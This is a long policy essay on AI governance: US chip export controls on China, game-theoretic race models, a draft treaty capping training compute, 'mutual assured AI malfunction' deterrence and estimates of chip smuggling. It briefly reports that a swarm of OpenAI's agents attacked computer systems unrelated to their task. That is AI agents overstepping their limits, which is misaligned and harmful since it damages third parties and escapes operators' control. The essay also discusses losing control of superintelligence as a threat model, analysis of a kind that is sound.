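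US export controls on encryption could not stop the spread of software that anyone could copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan into a computer. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on retail encryption products.

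The obvious reply is that AI chips can't be copied for free as PGP could, because every new one has to come from one of a few advanced factories. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban today would not need to be especially invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires so many specialised chips and so much electricity. But they concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years.

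This reply works for chips but not for published methods and trained weights. These are information, as PGP was, and the encryption precedent fits them well. Running a trained model also takes so few chips that a government relying on chip controls has most of its power before the model exists.

The encryption controls also had more effect than people usually assume. Although PGP was freely available, the big software companies obeyed the law, so for most of a decade many people outside the United States used weaker encryption than they otherwise would have. The policy also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened "export" ciphers, which attackers could exploit. The precedent is therefore evidence that a government can't keep software from determined people, but also that a failing control can change what most people use, sometimes for the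 worse.

### What the premises would rule out

If all five premises are true, a permanent worldwide stop is very unlikely, but they would do much less to show that governments cannot delay development, impose safety rules at home, or keep chips from a particular rival. Koonin's main comparison is with nuclear nonproliferation, which he writes "succeeded in slowing but not preventing proliferation". Many people would consider a similar result for AI well worth having. He also favours requiring American developers to document their models' capabilities and safety tests for a government body.

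The premises are also in tension. If knowledge spreads so easily that nobody can contain it, a lead in AI is short-lived and winning the race brings less than Trump suggests. The premises could both hold if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one, which is possible but needs its own evidence. And if Sacks is right that the lead is six to nine months, a safety rule that delayed American models by one month would use up only part of it.

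Four of the premises are largely factual. The premise about states' goals is partly a political forecast, and a serious accident could change those goals quickly.

| Premise | What can be checked | What remains possible even if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spreads | How soon others match a leading model, and how much compute they need | Denying chips; protecting weights that are still secret |
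| A state that slows falls behind | The size of the lead and how fast rivals are closing it | Safety rules that cost less time than the lead |
| One defector is enough | Which states, companies or groups could train a frontier model | Delay; pressure on the few that could |
| Officials learn too late | What developers must report, and how long agencies take to act | Powers granted in advance |
| States want AI too much | Present laws, budgets and negotiating positions | Agreement after a crisis or a change of government |

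Barnett lists fifteen developments that could, over time, leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments can still act because AI chips and the factories that make them remain concentrated in a few places. He can't say when governments will lose that ability, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

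### Resilience as a policy

Someone who expects capable models to spread anyway can still try to limit the harm they do. Koonin wants governments to harden critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and get better at detecting and countering hostile systems. He compares this to civil defence. He also supports screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can catch a dangerous order whichever AI model helped design it, but Koonin warns that AI may help people design sequences that the screening databases don't recognise.

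In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put resilience at the centre of their programme and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed at which AI transforms society is limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by what the models can do. If so, societies have some time to adapt, and reforming institutions matters as much as what happens inside AI companies.

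They do not think regulation is futile. They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and they want a broad set of defences, including resilience. They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, giving the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe.

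How far resilience can replace control depends on the kind of harm. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack and patch the flaw that let the attackers in. Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could, and a society may not get a second chance to defend itself against those. Even for lesser harms, defenders need time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools, so a policy that only delays a model's spread can still make resilience work better.

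## The dispute over denying China advanced chips

Both sides of the American argument over selling chips to China want the United States to lead in AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would make most of the sales, told a Senate committee on 3 December that America must win the global competition and should always get the most advanced chips first (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the sales banned, also wants an American lead. They disagree about whether China will fall behind or build its own chips if it can't buy American ones, and about how much a lead of a year or two would matter.

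### The case for denial

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the American advantage in AI rests entirely on computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from December 2025, he writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He compared the chip plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the time. He expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He attributes much of this gap to the American and allied controls on chipmaking machines.

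If chips are America's only advantage over China in AI, selling them to China gives up that advantage. McGuire calculated that shipping three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, slightly more computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has. The three million chips would account for only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026.

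Amodei also made a safety argument for export controls in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can take time for safety without the other pulling ahead. If the United States has a two-year lead, it can take six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time for safety. He therefore preferred export controls, though he added that the plan "may be futile".

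By September 2026 Amodei thought the time had come to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it well. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the same essay urged Washington to keep AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November Amodei again favoured "holding the line on export controls" during any talks with China.

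Some arithmetic shows why he links the two policies. David Sacks estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months. If American developers took one or two years longer to reach some level of ability, while Chinese developers kept to their present pace, China would get there first by three to eighteen months. Controls would have to delay Chinese developers by that much more just to keep the two countries even.

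The same figures are awkward for Amodei, who assumed a two-year lead in his 2025 plan. That is roughly three times the lead Sacks reported after more than three years of chip controls. Supporters of the controls can reply that the lead would have been even shorter without them, or that Washington enforced them badly.

Other critics doubt that a lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export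 controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) wins the whole contest.

Amodei holds something close to that belief. He told ChinaTalk that powerful AI would be like a new country of ten million people, each with the abilities of a Nobel prizewinner in every field. To keep AI from a rival government, someone who expects this within a few years will make large sacrifices that someone who expects AI to be more like electricity or the internet will not.

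Anthropic also has a commercial interest in denial. Denial would leave its Chinese competitors with less computing power, and Anthropic would lose no chip revenue because it sells no chips. It also rents many chips, which might be easier to get if fewer went to China. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This interest doesn't settle the matter, because Amodei held his view long before the share sale and McGuire, who works at a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion.

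Chhabra (2025), who worked on national security policy at Anthropic, urged the Senate to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Developers can use a lead to make time for safety work only if they are willing to let it shrink, and a government that wants the largest possible lead may never think it is the right time to do that.

### The case for selling

Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, and switching later is expensive. Without access to Nvidia's chips, they have to turn to Huawei and help fix its software. Their purchases fund Huawei's research, and in time Huawei has a product to sell to the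 rest of the world. Huang's first principle in his Senate statement was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

The lost revenue is large. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales, so it also loses money if those sales are blocked.

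McGuire answers that Huawei already has plenty of customers. Chinese factories are short of advanced machines and memory, so extra orders can't raise their output by much. For the same reason, he thinks Chinese companies would use American chips in addition to every domestic chip they could get, and Huawei would lose few sales. He also argues that selling chips to Chinese cloud companies would weaken American influence by helping them compete abroad. American cloud companies dominate the world market partly because their Chinese rivals lack chips. In December 2025 he found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

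Amodei disputes the timescale. He conceded to ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. In January 2026, according to Analytics India Magazine, he said that tying a rival to American supply chains might make sense for telecoms equipment, but not for something as powerful as AI. He compared H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison will persuade only people who already share his expectations, because an H200 can run a shopping assistant as well as train a dangerous model.

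Chinese commentary offers some support to both sides. Nvidia's H200 shipments had halted by late November, and Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, asked Chinese analysts about the effects. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies that had planned to use H200s to answer users' queries would have to reconsider, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips, which is what Huang predicts. But Xiang Ligang, an industry commentator, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are so expensive. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an incentive to praise Chinese chips, which makes Xiang's admission somewhat more credible.

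Export controls may hold China back at the frontier but strengthen it elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American restrictions have encouraged China to concentrate on cheap open-weight models and on getting AI into factories, vehicles and public services. Such models appeal to countries and companies with little computing power. The United States could keep its advantage in chips and still lose influence over which AI models much of the world uses.

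In July 2026, Anthropic was accusing several Chinese developers of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, since US startups such as Cursor build on them. He also said that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Amodei responded that he opposes chip sales to China but does not object to open models as such, as reported in *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A person could consistently agree with Sacks about models and with Amodei about chips.

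Sacks invests in technology, and Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips. Huang also has a credibility problem. For years he said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. On 1 December he spent nearly twelve hours before a House committee, mostly saying that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Two days later he told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone. His argument about Huawei could still be right, but selling under licence is a safer policy if the seller can tell where its chips go.

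The hearings also showed how little support Huang has in Congress. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican committee chairman, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused him of putting profit before national security (both in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

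### The costs to allies

Allied companies lose sales as well. ASML can't ship its best machines to China, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to sell advanced memory there. Since the November 2026 rule, data centres in the five countries it lists as high-risk may have to wait for a US licence even if they serve only local customers.

Rhodium Group's analysts think American policymakers assume too readily that other governments will trade sovereignty for access to US technology. They point to the summer of 2026, when Washington used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model for users everywhere. Companies and middle-sized powers took this as a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The analysts also note that the American lead in chips depends on single suppliers in Europe and Asia, so an administration that alienates the suppliers'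 home countries risks losing the cooperation it needs to deny China advanced chips.

Defenders of the controls can answer that allies would lose far more if China led in AI. That may be true, but the Dutch and South Korean companies bear their losses now, and their governments did not choose the American timetable.

### China's answer

Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay as if it were American policy. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and, according to Stan's headline, accused Amodei of following a "Cold War script". Chinese researchers quoted in the Global Times made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang said that Amodei admits a slowdown needs China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

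Xiang's objection is serious, and some Americans share it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that permanently fixes it in second place. He would threaten to restrict China's access to technology in order to obtain mutual limits. Amodei wants to keep denying China advanced chips while the two governments talk, which gives Beijing less reason to agree.

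China protested again on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the remote-access rule. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an abuse of American jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure.

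China protests about being denied American chips but has also discouraged its own companies from buying them. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. McGuire interprets the refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, arguing that China had too little computing power to turn any away. Beijing may instead be accepting a temporary shortage to guarantee customers for domestic chipmakers. If so, it is creating Huawei's protected market itself, and US decisions to sell or withhold chips will do little to change its policy.

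China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting mineral exports. In August 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on memory and more chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. This was a response to American tariffs, but it showed how much damage such controls could do. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week that May because it was short of rare-earth magnets.

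In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced much wider rare-earth controls. The truce that followed suspended both measures for a year. In this case, Chinese retaliation, or the fear of it, did lead the United States to pause an export control.

More recent measures have been milder. On 22 June 2026, after the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of firms linked to China's military, Beijing barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American firms. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judges the step largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but warns of delays and higher costs for American rare-earth projects. Two of the ten firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to Washington's plan to reduce its dependence on China. Beijing also barred another 46 American firms from selling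 to Chinese government agencies, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026).

China can put pressure on allies in the same way. *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry offered to keep easing rare-earth licences for Europe and said it hoped Europe would help with licences for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods. European governments control advanced chipmaking machines as dual-use goods. Rhodium Group's analysts think China's control of raw materials, magnets and batteries would most harm makers of robots, vehicles and other devices, so the industries harmed by retaliation may have nothing to do with AI chips.

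### Recursive self-improvement and the predictions that differ

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds (2 December 2026), argues that each party is giving something up and underestimating the loss. Beijing gives up American chips to become self-reliant. The American hawks give up Chinese revenue and some of their own speed, and the doves give up tighter controls in the hope that Chinese dependence will turn into leverage. Goujon and Reynolds expect President Trump not to settle on either policy. The United States would then lose revenue and provoke China without closing the loopholes, and China would keep building its own industry.

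They think the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement. AI already helps write code and tune chips, but models can't yet build their successors without people. If full self-improvement comes soon and gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could matter more than anything that happens to Huawei in the 2030s. If its effects are gradual, market share, software habits and alliances matter more, and Huang's argument is stronger.

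In the meantime, the two cases imply different things about events that people can measure:

| What to measure | If the case for denial is right | If the case for selling is right |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly output of AI computing power | About 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions | A rising share, as captive customers pay for better chips |
| Chinese demand when H200s are available | Companies buy them and every domestic chip as well | Companies buy fewer domestic chips |
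| The gap between the best American and Chinese models | Widens as Washington tightens the controls | Stays at some months, or narrows |
| AI data centres outside China | Few use Chinese chips | Huawei wins customers abroad |

McGuire's forecast for Huawei is the easiest to check. In the generous version, he assumes the company will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huang's warning is harder to refute because it has no numbers or dates. To prove him right, Huawei would have to grow faster than it would have with Nvidia's chips on sale in China. Growth alone would not be enough, because China was already supporting its chip industry through a national investment fund set up in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that American computing power in 2030 could be 3 to 17 times what Chinese firms can use, depending on American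 policy and how well Chinese factories do.

Amodei defends the lead over China as time for safety work, so his argument also depends on American developers at some point releasing models later than they could.

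## The case for international limits, and for national limits without them

Both supporters and opponents of selling chips to China treat AI as a contest that one country will win. Two other groups accept that countries compete, but think governments can still limit AI development. One group wants limits that bind all the leading developers at once. The other thinks a government can start with its own companies, and suspects that talk of a race is partly a way to avoid regulation.

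### Two ways to model the race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Each country's best choice depends on what it fears most. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| A's choice | B's choice | If each most fears losing | If each most fears a shared disaster |
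|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Restrain | Race | 0, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | Restrain | 10, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each side most fears losing, A should race whatever B does. Racing gives A 10 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise of restraint, because each does better by breaking its own.

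The numbers in the last column come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls this situation a trust dilemma. If B shows restraint, A gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing, because even the winner of a race risks a war or losing control of its own AI. If B races, A does better by racing too. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, but restraint requires each side to trust the other.

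A need not trust B completely. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. That threshold depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If restraining alone were worth −80 instead of 0, because B would then dominate A for good, A would have to be about 91% sure of B's restraint.

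Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race should accept the second model. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. But a rival that believed this might attack before the project was finished. An AI that strong would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

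One of their own examples shows how a government could still choose to race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, with results they consider equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. To change that decision, someone would have to convince the officials that China was less than 10% likely to build it if they held back.

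The two governments may also see the situation differently. If A most fears disaster but B most fears losing, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the first model much better than the second.

### A treaty with a limit on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for governments that accept the second model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. The researchers describe their numbers as best guesses, which negotiators would revise.

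| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free of controls |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100e | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

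The limit on new models is very low by current standards. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger than the limit allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above it in mid-2025.

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and register its location and chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The 16 H100e threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered would be of little use for a forbidden run.

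The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored run in writing. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

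The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea" but think is necessary because better methods would weaken the limits. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a training run at the legal limit would match Grok 4 in less than six years. The draft would therefore allow only approved techniques in monitored runs. As well as regulating data centres, it would limit what thousands of scientists may study.

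Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign the treaty. The United States would also lose its lead under it, and everyone would miss some benefits of better AI. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits as political support grows.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a voluntary halt would fail. They say that armies want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret and keep going itself.

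*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival approaching superintelligence might control the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives a state a reason to disable the rival's project first.

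A rival state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run or make chips fail. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The builder would struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

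A credible threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If the threat lowers the payoff for racing alone in the first model from 10 to 4, below the 5 for mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in roughly this position without any treaty. But they want governments to make it safer by agreeing which acts would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see that ordinary AI services are harmless. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

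Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they are unsure that cyberattacks alone would work. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat may therefore be least credible early on, when sabotage would be least dangerous, and most credible during a crisis.

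States would also have to recognise a dangerous project, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. The draft treaty also relies on force as a last resort, and it gathers chips into declared sites partly to make them easier to disable. But it sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, whereas under the sabotage proposal each state decides for itself when to act.

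### Amodei's third step and China's position

Dario Amodei asks for less than either proposal. His plan, published in September 2026, has three steps: placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he proposes no limit on compute in the third step. In November he praised a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

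The Toda Peace Institute objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies cannot manage them. It proposes a United Nations process on checking frontier AI, and wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

China's official texts also favour a UN role. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on the level of risk, and for discussions within the UN about an international AI institution. It opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added proposals for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

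Neither text calls for a pause or a limit on training compute. Beijing is asking for wider access to AI as well as safety, so the draft treaty would require a large change in its position. The testing and human-control provisions are more compatible with Amodei's third step, but he would keep the export controls that the 2023 initiative opposes.

### Whether there is a race

Critics of the race narrative question the assumption that China is trying to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, titled his study of the subject *The most dangerous fiction*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that people in the West do nearly all the talking about a race for global dominance, that many of them stand to profit from it, and that the real race to human-level AI is mostly among American companies.

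The Cairo Review describes how American policymakers moved in 2021 and 2022 from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying about China in particular. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Companies have found this focus on China useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on training with copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China.

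The argument that China is racing to build advanced AI can be self-serving and still be correct. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change, partly because of what Americans say. According to Stan, the Chinese robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan thinks that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

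If the fastest race is among American companies, the US government can slow it by law without China's consent. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, made a similar argument on a Carnegie Council podcast, describing technology as the result of deliberate human decisions. Karpf doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves, so he criticises Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it.

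Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This counts against a long national halt, but much less against a short delay for testing. A testing rule also protects Americans from accidents with American models whatever China does. And six months is the time a Chinese company would need to reach the current American level, while nobody knows how much longer it would need to build superintelligence.

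### Technologies that states gave up

Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often decline to pursue technologies that look useful. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made a related argument that year in *Paths Untaken*. Decisions not to pursue a technology are easy to overlook because they leave little evidence.

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is one example of an international limit. Countries agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone else. They did this before such lasers had become common on the battlefield, although a Chinese state company was already advertising one. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent, but point out that it does not stop a country from testing such a weapon. A rule that banned only the use and transfer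 of superintelligence would be useless if the danger began when someone built it.

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpiles destroyed, without waiting for a treaty. This helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but a country that gave up superintelligence while a rival secretly built it might have no comparable protection.

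Neither weapon had much commercial value, so governments gave up little by renouncing them. Grace's example of human genetic modification is closer to AI because it could make a country more competitive. Hardly any country has pursued it, even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. But no large industry depended on it when governments restricted it.

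## How many restricted chips China obtains anyway

Chinese companies get restricted American chips through diversion and remote access. Diversion means buying controlled chips in a permitted country and moving them to China in breach of US law. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Jensen Huang, who had long denied this was happening, told the Senate on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". Remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips that stay abroad, was generally legal until November 2026.

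ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written soon after a large smuggling indictment in March 2026, estimates what each source contributes:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
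| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, rented and smuggled chips supply about half of the compute that Chinese companies can use. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also puts the share at "almost half". Chinese companies obtained more than two-thirds of that compute legally, so the controls fell short more because of what they allowed than because people broke them.

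### How chips reach China

In the typical court case, a company in a permitted country orders servers, saying it will use them itself, and brokers then send them to China. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists several such cases. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips through a property company in Tampa. In another case, involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, one defendant has pleaded guilty, and prosecutors say workers labeled the chips with a fictitious brand name. Singapore's police raided 22 locations in February 2025 and charged three people over servers supposedly meant for a shell company.

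Some suspected intermediaries are real cloud companies that install some of the chips they buy and may send the rest elsewhere. They are harder to catch than shell companies because they can show inspectors real data centres. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had an obvious use for.

Some of the smaller transactions appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong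 Kong and mainland China. These sums are far smaller than those in the big criminal cases. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly named, so its findings show that the routes exist and who uses them, but are little help in estimating the total.

Some of the chips appear to reach leading Chinese AI developers. According to the House committee, a senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

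### What the smuggling estimates rest on

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. Its median is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, in which it found chips worth nearly 300,000 H100e that someone had allegedly diverted or could not account for. Two cases dominate its list of diversions:

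| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, a US server maker | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
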